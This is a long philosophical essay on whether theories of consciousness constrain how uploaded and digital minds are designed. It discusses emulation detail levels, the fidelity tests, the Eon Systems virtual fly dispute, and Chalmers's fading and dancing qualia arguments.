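# Whether theories of consciousness constrain the design of uploaded and digital minds

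## Uploads, emulations and the design choices they involve

Mind uploading is the proposal to make a computer model of a particular person's brain so that the person, or at least that person's mind, continues in the model. Nobody has done it. An upload would be one kind of digital mind, a mind run on a computer, which engineers could either copy from a brain or design from scratch. Whoever builds a digital mind has to decide how much of the brain to reproduce and what machine to run it on. People disagree about whether theories of consciousness should settle those decisions. The disagreement matters because a wrong choice might produce a model that talks and acts like the original person but feels nothing.

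"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious when there is something it is like, for the system, to be in its current state. Having a toothache feels like something, while being a thermostat presumably doesn't. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary to illustrate how hard consciousness is to check from outside. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never left a black-and-white room, so she does not know what it is like to see red. If the story is right, a complete physical description of an upload could leave open whether the upload has any experience at all.

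A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a whole brain as well as its outward behaviour. A model that gets the outputs right by some other means is only a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Emulations can vary in fidelity, meaning how closely they match the original by a stated measure, so a model can be an emulation and still be a poor one.

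### Being conscious and being the same person

Most people want to know whether they would survive uploading. Chalmers splits this into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences as you, but you would still die if someone killed you and spared the twin.

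The answer to the second question may depend on the procedure. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record each layer and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate individual neurons and replace them one by one until none are left. Non-destructive uploading would copy the brain and leave it intact. Chalmers did not expect a scanner that could do this soon, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that non-invasive methods still cannot resolve single neurons.

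Non-destructive uploading casts doubt on whether a person survives being uploaded. If Dave's brain is copied and left intact, the result is BioDave, who has the old brain, and DigiDave, the copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave's brain would turn DigiDave into Dave. Gradual uploading, however, suggests that Dave could survive. If one per cent of his brain is replaced each month for a hundred months, no single month looks like the one in which he dies. If the process is sped up to hours, then seconds, it starts to look like destructive uploading. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before a destructive upload, and he regards the gradual kind as the safest. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death in the related case of a teletransporter that rebuilds a person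 from new matter.

For a designer, whether an upload is conscious and whether the original person survives as that upload are clearly separate questions. Suppose two finished uploads are identical in every working part, but one was made by gradual replacement and the other from a scan. If a theory bases consciousness only on how a system now works, the same conclusion must apply to both. A theory of personal survival can still distinguish between them, because it can include how each upload was made or whether the original is still alive.

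### From a brain to a running model

The usual route to an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, starts with recording neurons in a living brain and, where possible, switching some of them on or off to see what the others do. After the animal dies, researchers fix the brain's structure with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the sections with electron microscopes. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct the tracing. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body. If the model behaves differently from the animal, it is missing something.

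A fruit fly brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 illustrates the design choices an emulation involves. It covered more than 127,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, with wiring from a real connectome. The team tuned a single number, the strength assigned to every synapse, so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 hertz drove a motor neuron for the fly's feeding tube to about 80 per cent of its maximum. The tuned model agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming. Among other simplifications, it had no body and no gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, and its neurons stayed silent unless something drove them.

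### Choices a designer cannot avoid

The definition of an emulation requires a match in causal workings "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so someone has to choose that level, or grain. A coarse model gives each group of neurons one number, its average firing rate. Shiu's team used point neurons, which add up their inputs and fire on reaching a threshold. Finer models divide each neuron into compartments with their own electrical behaviour, and models can be finer still, down to single molecules. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguish eleven levels. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it is a central, unresolved question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

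Neuromodulation is the slow, widespread adjustment of neural activity by chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine. A wiring diagram shows little of it. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in a worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on anatomy, because some travel outside the synapses. Most brain models still omit neuromodulation. The fly model included the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin but treated them as ordinary excitatory cells.

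Designers make two decisions about time that are easy to confuse. One is the time step, the smallest interval at which the model updates, which can range from large fractions of a second down to microseconds. The other is the model's speed relative to real time. A Japanese group's 2021 simulation of a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time. A slow model can still put every event in the right order, but it could not hold a conversation with anyone outside the simulation.

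Engineers mostly treat hardware as a matter of cost and speed, but on some theories of consciousness it also determines whether an emulation is conscious. The same wiring diagram can run on machines that are physically very different. A single graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system. *FPGAFly* (2026) puts a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and cites an earlier simulation on Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip, whose physical circuits are laid out like networks of neurons.

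A brain model also needs something to sense and something to move. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) holds that a connectome-based model must come with an accurate body model and an interface through which the nervous system acts on the world. A developer can instead improvise the interface. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that a developer, Alex Wormuth, fed images from the video game DOOM into the visual neurons of a simulated fly connectome and turned the resulting activity into moving, turning and shooting. He invented the links between cells and game commands, since a fly has no neurons for actions such as firing a gun.

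Finally, designers must decide which settings can be changed while the model is running and who can change them, including whether an uploaded person can change their own. The synapse strength in Shiu's model is one value in a program, and anyone with access can double it. Settings that affect an uploaded person's mood, memory or attention would be equally open to change unless designers restricted them.

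### Where the engineering stands

Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for four species, as of September 2025:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten datasets | about 150, in the head |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete brain; complete male brain and nerve cord | tens of thousands |
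| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | about one million, in the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | about 100 from a single probe |

Even these entries somewhat overstate the field's progress. The recordings of a million mouse neurons sample activity twice a second, far too slowly to catch individual spikes, and human experts had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. No experiment has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with every spike resolved.

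Data is now a bigger obstacle to brain emulation than processing power. The same group estimates that one current graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain of point neurons, though it has well under a third of the memory required. Maps of wiring can keep growing because researchers can image dead tissue for as long as they need. Recording from a large living brain, however, runs into physical limits, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that cell-by-cell recording of a whole human brain will never be possible. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. Matching the available recordings would not be enough, since different settings of neurons and synapses can produce much the same overall activity.

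The largest model of a human brain was built without detailed wiring data. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on some 14,000 graphics processors. The model's output correlated at 0.75 with real brain-scan signals across the cortex. Yet Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one member's brain, which was a million times too coarse to show a cell. The team also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model is therefore still a simulation rather than an emulation.

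Progress since then has been uneven. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The male fly map, with over 166,000 neurons, appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026, although Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted an earlier release. IlSoftware.it rightly warns that such a map is not a digital copy of a fly, since it leaves out much of the cells' electrical behaviour and chemistry. Asimov Press argues that a full mouse map could be finished in about five years for $100 million, whereas a 2023 estimate put proofreading alone at $7 billion or more. It also finds a human emulation plausible within a few decades. That forecast is hopeful, because it rests on three recent techniques that nobody has yet combined on a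 whole mouse brain.

### How a theory of consciousness could bear on a design

Theories of consciousness disagree about the features a designer has to choose. Functionalist theories hold that consciousness depends on functional organisation, meaning what a system's parts do and how they affect one another, whatever they are made of. Causal-structure theories, chiefly integrated information theory, hold that it depends on a physical system's causal power over itself, so two machines running the same program can differ in consciousness. Biological theories hold that it depends on properties of living systems.

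A theory of consciousness could supply a design requirement, a property that a system must have to be conscious according to the theory. Integrated information theory might require neuromorphic hardware, for example. A theory could also supply an acceptance test that an emulation must pass to count as successful, such as whether it falls asleep and wakes as the original did. A weaker theory is enough for this, one that identifies a reliable sign of consciousness in brains like ours but doesn't explain what consciousness is in every possible system. Or a theory could suggest design goals, kinds of experience that designers aim to produce because they judge them good. No theory of consciousness is enough by itself to justify these goals, because it might predict which designs would yield a calm or selfless mind, but not whether such a mind is better.

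The basic argument that designers need a theory concerns requirements, and it runs as follows.

1. An upload is worth having only if it is conscious.
2. Theories disagree about what makes a system conscious.
3. The available designs differ in just those respects on which the theories disagree.
4. So a designer who wants an upload worth having needs a theory of consciousness.

Premise 1 is plausible for people who hope to live on as uploads. Without consciousness, Chalmers writes, an upload's life would have "greatly diminished meaning and value", and arguably the person would not exist. The premise is false of emulations in general, because a researcher testing epilepsy drugs on a model brain gains nothing from its being conscious and might much prefer that it were not. Premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 3 holds most clearly for hardware, since integrated information theory may imply that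 one machine is conscious and another is not, even when a functionalist sees no relevant difference between them. It also holds for grain, because functionalists still have to say which functions matter for consciousness.

The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. Disagreement among theories matters to a designer only if the designer has to choose which of the brain's features to copy. A copy that reproduced every feature that could matter would include the one consciousness depends on, and nobody would need to know which one it was.

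## Can a faithful copy do without a theory of consciousness?

Many people who want to emulate brains hope to reproduce consciousness before they can explain it, by copying the brain accurately enough, just as a printer can reproduce a book in a language he cannot read if he copies every mark.

### Copying first and explaining later

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the fullest version of this plan in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Builders would need to know what the brain's parts do and how they affect one another, but not how those parts add up to intelligence or experience. Sandberg later called this assumption "nonorganicism".

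The plan depends on scale separation, which means that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, the brain's next state depends only on its present state at that level. A model could then replace anything finer with averages or random noise. Digital computers have such a level, so software that imitates an old games console can run its games by reproducing the logic of the chips and ignoring the electrons inside them. But chip designers work hard to create that separation, and the brain had no designer to do so. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an open question whether the brain has such a level and where it lies.

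Their eleven levels of detail are candidates for the cut-off. The first treats the brain as a set of psychological modules, the second treats it as connected regions, and the third models the average activity of each population of neurons. Level four models individual neurons and their firing. Level five adds the voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron's membrane. Levels six to nine add metabolites, proteins, the states of protein complexes and their positions inside the cell. Level ten models single molecules, and level eleven models quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most of the experts expected the cut-off to be between levels four and six.

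The choice of level makes an enormous difference to the cost. These are Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a human brain in real time, as of 2008:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | When a $1 million supercomputer could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing neurons and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
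| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

The dates are based on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at a steady rate, and the first was too early. The Fudan University simulation needed hardware that cost far more than a million dollars, and it still had too few synapses per neuron.

Sandberg and Bostrom also propose a series of increasingly demanding success criteria. The first are a list of the brain's parts and a complete scan, which together make a database of one brain. The next is a running model that shows basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A better model would show the species' full range of behaviour, and a better one still would resemble one individual's brain more than anyone else's. At the highest level, the emulation might fill the original person's social role, have experiences of the kind the original brain would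 have had, or be the same person. Observers could check every criterion up to the social role. Consciousness is a separate criterion, so a copy could pass every observable check and still leave open whether it has experiences.

Seventeen years later, the necessary level of detail was still unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether a faithful emulation needs only a neuron-by-neuron reconstruction or must go down to individual molecules and their shapes. They think hormones, ion concentrations and glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) might also matter, among other things. They propose to collect every kind of data they can from individual worms, young zebrafish and flies, and then find out which details a model needs, which they call a "strictly empirical question". They leave consciousness out of their report altogether, which makes the question much easier to treat as empirical.

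### Paying for detail

Adding detail to an emulation costs money, so somebody has to decide how much to include. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, treat this as a problem of getting the most fidelity from a budget. They use “fidelity” to mean how well the emulation's characteristics, above all its behaviour, match those of the original person.

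Software that traces neurons through brain scans misses some synapses, as proofreaders found with the brain of a fruit fly larva. If synapses store memories, a missed one could distort or erase one of the upload's memories. Running the software longer catches more synapses, but fewer with each extra hour.

Simulating the neurons themselves also takes computation. A detailed model of one neuron may have thousands of compartments. Modellers can merge some of them and keep the neuron's responses roughly the same, but the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for how many are enough.

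Running the model involves similar choices. Too long a time step makes neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Shortening the step reduces this error, but halving it typically doubles the computation. Computers normally store a number in 64 bits, but some brain models use eight or fewer, down to a single bit. Using fewer bits for each synapse saves a lot of memory across a whole brain.

Each of these simplifications may matter little on its own, but their effects could add up. Linssen and Koene compare them to the genetics of intelligence, in which hundreds of gene variants each have a tiny effect.

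Linssen and Koene want functional tests to decide which simplifications are acceptable. Some tests would compare the network's activity with a real brain's, including how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. The upload could also take standard tests of memory, language and planning, or answer questions about private memories. The aim is to match the original person, so the upload of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene admit that nobody has agreed on a set of tests, and that passing even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient for fidelity. Becoming an upload might also change someone's personality, so they suggest testing immediately after the procedure.

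They assume as an axiom that emulation is feasible and leave the debates about consciousness and personal identity outside the scope of their paper. They write that a simulated brain "would experience sensations", but none of their tests could confirm this, because the tests measure whether the upload remembers, reasons and reacts like the original.

This is a serious gap for anyone buying an upload. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations at different prices and levels of fidelity. They also point out that some biological processes, such as the regulation of local blood flow, may affect behaviour in ways that are very hard to detect. A sensible company would drop those processes first. Suppose two versions have identical test scores, but one is cheaper because it leaves out something that experience depends on. Customers would choose the cheaper version, and nobody would notice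 the loss.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thinks simpler copies would leave out a great deal. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) asks whether a connectome would be enough to reproduce someone's mind, and points out that it omits neuromodulation. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Hormones such as testosterone, much of which comes from outside the brain, also affect behaviour. Drugs can make a person calm or excited, probably without changing a single connection.

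So an upload made from wiring alone might be a sluggish version of an energetic person. Mandelbaum thinks this leaves functionalists with two uncomfortable options. They can hold that the functions that matter to the mind happen below the level of the neuron. He calls this subneural functionalism, and it undermines the main attraction of emulation, which was that builders could ignore most of the biology. Or they can accept a biological theory, on which consciousness needs the brain's own machinery and a computer copy wouldn't be conscious. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, not that it is true.

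Mandelbaum's argument works well against anyone who proposes to upload a bare connectome. It is much weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose fifth level of emulation already includes some effects of neuromodulation. A model can represent dopamine as a concentration that changes how neurons respond, without tracking each molecule. Mandelbaum says emulation would be entirely unfeasible for the foreseeable future if it required a molecule-for-molecule copy, but the importance of neuromodulators is no reason to think it does. Ordinary tests would also reveal most of the omissions he describes. For example, friends would notice if an energetic person was sluggish after being uploaded.

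Mandelbaum also argues that consciousness matters even to people who want uploads only as cheap researchers. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads without feelings might have no motives and do no work. If he is right, a lack of consciousness would be easy to detect, because the upload would do nothing. But if the model's neurons drive its simulated muscles as the original's did, the upload will get up and go to work whether or not it feels anything. The troubling case is an upload that works normally but feels nothing, because its behavior would not reveal the lack.

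### Relevant to what?

Sandberg and Bostrom, quoted by Mandelbaum, ask for a model that has "all relevant properties" of the brain. Experiments can show which properties are relevant to behaviour. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) found that their fly brain model, described earlier, was wrong about a type of neuron called Usnea. In real flies these cells are important for extending the feeding tube, but in the model they made no difference. The team suspected that Usnea cells work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model ignored. When they disabled a gene that the cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved much as they do when the cells are silent, which suggests that the model was wrong about Usnea because it left out neuropeptides.

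The method worked because neuropeptides affect whether a fly extends its feeding tube. It could not have found a process that affects only what the fly feels. A process important to human experience might also affect what people say about their experience, so leaving it out might at first make the upload's reports wrong. But engineers adjust a model until its outputs match the original's. They could often correct the reports by adjusting something else, and they would have no way of telling whether they had also restored the experience.

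Testers should examine the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but they still have to choose what to compare. If every simulated neuron fires exactly when the original would have fired, the model is accurate at the level of firing, but the testers still don't know whether the chemistry inside each neuron mattered to experience. Checking the chemistry would leave the same question about individual molecules. Whatever level of detail the testers stop at, they are assuming that experience doesn't depend on anything finer.

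Adding more detail doesn't remove this assumption. Going from level four to level ten multiplies the computation by 10²⁵, but the computer still contains only numbers that describe molecules. Only a physical duplicate would leave nothing out, and Mandelbaum observes that making one would be cloning a brain, not emulating it. Choosing a level of detail therefore requires the view that consciousness depends only on what the model reproduces at that level.

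Making a faithful copy requires less than a complete theory of consciousness. Some functionalists think a mental state is conscious when many other processes in the brain can use it, while others think it is conscious when the mind has a further thought about it. A designer who copies all the functions at the right level of detail gets both features, and so need not decide which functions matter. But copying doesn't settle whether functions are enough for consciousness, or what level of detail is right.

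The usual reply is that behaviour and self-report are also the only evidence we have that other people are conscious. We believe our neighbours are conscious without proof or a theory, so on this view we shouldn't require more for an upload.

It would be unreasonable to ask for proof that an upload is conscious. But we know more about a neighbour than how they behave. They have the same kind of brain as we do, and each of us knows from our own case that such a brain can be conscious. This is why doctors take seriously the possibility that a completely paralysed patient is awake, even though the patient does nothing. An upload shares the behaviour but not the biology. Theories of consciousness disagree about how much the missing biology matters, so the comparison with other people can't settle whether an upload is conscious.

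An upload's reports would still be some evidence of consciousness, and better evidence than a chatbot's. A language model has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings, so it could produce such descriptions without feeling anything. If engineers built an emulation neuron by neuron, never trained it to talk about consciousness, and it said that it was in pain, the words would come from a copy of the process that leads people to say so. A functionalist could reasonably conclude that it was in pain. Someone who thinks pain depends on living cells could agree that the emulation had copied everything that causes the words, but deny that it had copied the pain. The upload's reports are therefore good evidence only for people who already accept that a functional copy could be conscious.

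### Eon Systems' fruit fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. The video shows the fly's brain activity alongside. Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined existing models of the fly's brain, visual system and body. The main brain model was by Shiu and colleagues, and the body had 87 joints in a physics simulator. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Software reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the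 body, and turns their activity into commands such as walking forward or grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

Eon Systems had to guess at much of the connection between brain and body. The original scan covered only the brain, so nobody could trace the neurons to the muscles. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a handful. Eon admits that it chose by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, how strongly a neuron's firing should affect movement. The visual activity shown in the video has little effect on what the simulated fly does. The simulated fly also cannot learn, and has no hunger or hormones to change how it responds. Mandelbaum had expected the body to be a small obstacle once engineers could copy a whole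 brain. Eon did not have a full functional copy of the brain, but its experience suggests that the body won't be simple either.

Andregg also credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain what this measured. The most likely source is the 2024 brain model's 91 per cent agreement with experiments, which Shiu's team measured before anyone attached the model to a virtual body. If so, the figure does not measure how accurately the fly in the video behaves.

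Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, reports a different figure from the company, that the virtual neurons' firing matches a real fly's with 95 per cent accuracy. The published work doesn't obviously support that description, but it does include a 95 per cent figure for predicting behaviour. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in real flies to see which ones made the fly extend its feeding tube, and the model predicted the result correctly for 101 of them. However, only 14 types had the effect, so a model that always predicted no effect would have scored 87 per cent. The more impressive result is that the model identified ten of the 14 with only one false positive.

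Critics objected mainly to the body. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, argues that the body's controllers conceal the brain model's mistakes. The controllers can already make the body walk, so even random signals could produce something that looks like a fly walking. In Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston suggests that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced with a script that makes the fly groom when it is dusty, feed when it touches sugar and otherwise walk forward. In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them.

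Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, called the video misleading. He supports mind uploading as a long-term goal, but says researchers still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves. He expects a true fly upload to take years or decades. Andregg's defence, in an interview quoted by Preserving Hope, is that uploading comes in degrees. Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that, if so, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload, as was any other model with real wiring.

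The critics are right about the video, but the brain model has better evidence behind it. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's connection strengths, activating its sugar-sensing neurons triggered the feeding motor neuron in only one of 100 runs. With the real connections, it did so every time, so the wiring carries information about how a fly feeds. A fair test of an upload would look for more evidence of this kind. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether the model has the internal compass found in real flies, and whether it carries one particular fly's memories.

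Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the virtual fly's experience is, but that the company takes the possibility seriously and wants to give the fly a rich environment. There is little harm in being careful, but the video is poor evidence that the fly has experiences. The controllers produce most of the fly-like movement, and they would do the same if a script replaced the brain model. An argument that the fly has experiences would have to rest on the brain model's simplified neurons. Better tests could show how closely those neurons behave like a fly's, but not whether their firing is enough for experience.

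According to Wright, Eon believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious, because reproducing every neuron's firing would also reproduce the person's feelings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that it is "a category error" to infer experience from a simulation of a conscious system. Eon may be right, but the claim that experience depends on nothing in the brain except the pattern of firing is itself a theory of consciousness. It needs its own argument, which a more accurate copy would not provide.

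## Functional organisation and the gradual replacement argument

Eon believes that copying the brain's firing would also copy its feelings. The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) asks what the person would feel along the way. He concludes that a system that works like a brain, part for part, has the same experiences as the brain, whatever it is made of.

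### What functional organisation is

A functional organisation is a pattern of cause and effect among the parts of a system. To specify one, you give the number of parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which present states and inputs produce later states and outputs. If sᵢ(t) is the state of part i at time t, and x(t) is the input, the rules for the parts have this form:

sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t))

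A further rule determines the output from the states of the parts. A physical system, whether made of neurons or silicon, has the organisation if it divides into n physical parts, each with the right number of states, that affect one another as the rules require.

Any system has many organisations, because you can divide it into larger or smaller parts. At a coarse grain, a brain is two hemispheres that affect each other. Chalmers uses a grain fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances, and he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organisation at that grain and are in matching states. The states have to match because your sleeping twin may share your organisation without having your experiences.

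David Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences as that system. He means this as a law of nature, so being able to coherently imagine an isomorph that feels nothing does not refute it, just as being able to imagine a world without relativity does not refute relativity. Even a dualist, who thinks experience is something over and above the physical brain, could accept the principle.

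If the principle is true, engineers making a faithful copy need not worry about unknowingly leaving out a process that affects only what the person feels. No such process would exist, because removing something could change the experience only if it also changed how the neurons affect one another.

Many people find the principle hard to believe. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in theory act out the organisation of a brain, with each person playing a neuron, and John Searle made a similar point with water pipes. It seems bizarre that either system would feel anything. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre that 10¹¹ neurons should feel anything, yet they do. Intuitions about strange systems therefore don't settle the question, and he tries to settle it with the gradual replacement argument.

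### Fading qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. The fading qualia argument is an attempt to derive an unbelievable conclusion from the opponent's view.

1. Suppose that a person's silicon isomorph feels nothing.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into that isomorph by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job.
3. Along the way, the person's experience would either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
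4. It is very implausible that it would vanish at a single step.
5. If it faded, someone partway through would be conscious and thinking normally, yet badly wrong about nearly everything they felt.
6. It is very implausible that a conscious being who is thinking normally could be so wrong.
7. So the silicon isomorph probably does have experiences.

Each chip takes in electrical signals and chemicals, computes a response and releases the right signals and chemicals. When two neighbouring neurons have both become chips, a digital link can replace the chemistry between them. If glial cells matter to how the system works, the surgeons replace those too.

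If the loss were sudden, surgeons could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron. In his later essay on uploading, Chalmers adds that they could replace the crucial component in ten or more smaller pieces. The experience would then either fade across the pieces or depend entirely on one of them, and that piece could be divided in the same way, down to a few molecules.

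Chalmers illustrates fading with Joe, who is about halfway through the process and is watching a basketball game. Joe says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow, that the crowd is deafening and that his head is throbbing. If his experience has faded, he sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. He is sincere, and he reasons as well as anyone.

Some real people are badly wrong about their experience. Patients with blindness denial insist that they can see, although they probably have no visual experience. But unlike Joe, these patients have something wrong with the way they form beliefs. Experience also fades in ordinary life, as when you fall asleep, but then your thinking and behaviour fade with it.

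In Searle's version, you realise that you are going blind as chips replace your neurons. You want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly report a red object. Your beliefs about your experience would be correct, but you could not act on them. Chalmers objects that nothing in your head could hold the new belief. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when you believed you could see, and Searle would hardly say that the chips hold the belief. Searle's story works only for a dualist who thinks that beliefs can change while the workings of the brain stay the same.

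A better reply is to deny that experience must either vanish at once or fade. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, appeals partly to vagueness. If there is a range of borderline cases in which the person is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious, vivid experience might give way to these cases and then to nothing, without there ever being someone like Joe who is definitely conscious and definitely wrong about his experience. This is easier to believe than experience vanishing when a single neuron is replaced. It is still odd that the borderline cases would come straight after vivid experience, because experience usually dims first when people drift into sleep or unconsciousness.

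### Dancing qualia

The fading argument, if it works, shows only that the isomorph feels something. It might still see blue where the original person sees red. People partway through the replacement would see colours in between, and they could be right about how vivid and varied those colours were, so none of them would be like Joe, who is wrong about both.

Chalmers has a separate argument for this case. Suppose your isomorph sees blue where you see red, and a series of systems runs from you to it, with 10 per cent of your parts replaced, then 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in at most a tenth of their parts.

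Suppose you are one of these neighbours and the other, Bill, has a silicon circuit where you have a neural one. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch. While your neural circuit is active, the apple on your desk looks red. When the surgeons flip the switch, the silicon circuit takes over, you become physically like Bill in every way that affects your thinking, and the apple looks blue. They could flip the switch back and forth, and the apple would look red, then blue, then red again. You would notice nothing, because the rest of your brain gets the same signals either way.

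This is harder to accept than Joe's mistake, since you are staring at the apple while its apparent colour changes. It would also raise a doubt about ordinary life, because the molecules in your neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience depended on these molecular details as well as on function, the colours you experience might be changing now without your noticing.

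*Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998) claims that the argument has a gap that nobody can close. The argument's appeal to noticing is certainly awkward. To notice a change, you have to compare what you see now with what you remember seeing. Your memory works the same way whichever circuit is running, so you would report no change whether or not there had been one. The argument must therefore also assume that experience doesn't change without the subject being able to tell.

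Chalmers admits some smaller gaps in the argument. It can't exclude very slight differences in the shade of a colour, or differences at the edge of vision where nobody is paying attention. It also can't fully deal with speed, which matters for emulations because large brain models have run hundreds of times slower than real time. A slow circuit can't stand in for part of a normal brain. The experiment could use a brain that was slow throughout, but slowing the whole brain might already have changed the colours it experiences. He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone could do that.

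### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Both arguments assume a chip that does everything a neuron does. Such a chip is easy to imagine if neurons only fire or stay silent. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that neurons do much more, so few materials could replace them.

Some signals travel outside synapses, such as the gas nitric oxide, which diffuses through brain tissue. A single dendrite, one of a neuron's branches, can release a transmitter locally without affecting the cell body. Neurons also change as they work, so a replacement would have to copy how the neuron's responses will change as well as what they are now. Other cells are involved too. In fruit flies, glial cells called astrocytes directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

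Cao compares silicon brains with green ones. Being pinkish-grey is not one of the brain's functions, but probably no collection of materials both looks green and does everything a brain does. If so, a working green duplicate would be impossible, even though greenness has nothing to do with thinking. A silicon duplicate might be impossible in the same way.

Cao points out that this is no objection to organisational invariance. The principle concerns systems with the same organisation as a brain, and it could be true even if every such system were a brain. Mogensen also observes that the laws of nature might allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the organisation that consciousness requires. Chalmers says that if silicon can't do what neurons do, there are no silicon isomorphs and his principle is unaffected. He is right, but this doesn't help someone who wants to be uploaded.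 In his essay on uploading, Chalmers assumes that isomorphs are possible, and says that they would be if the brain's components are computable.

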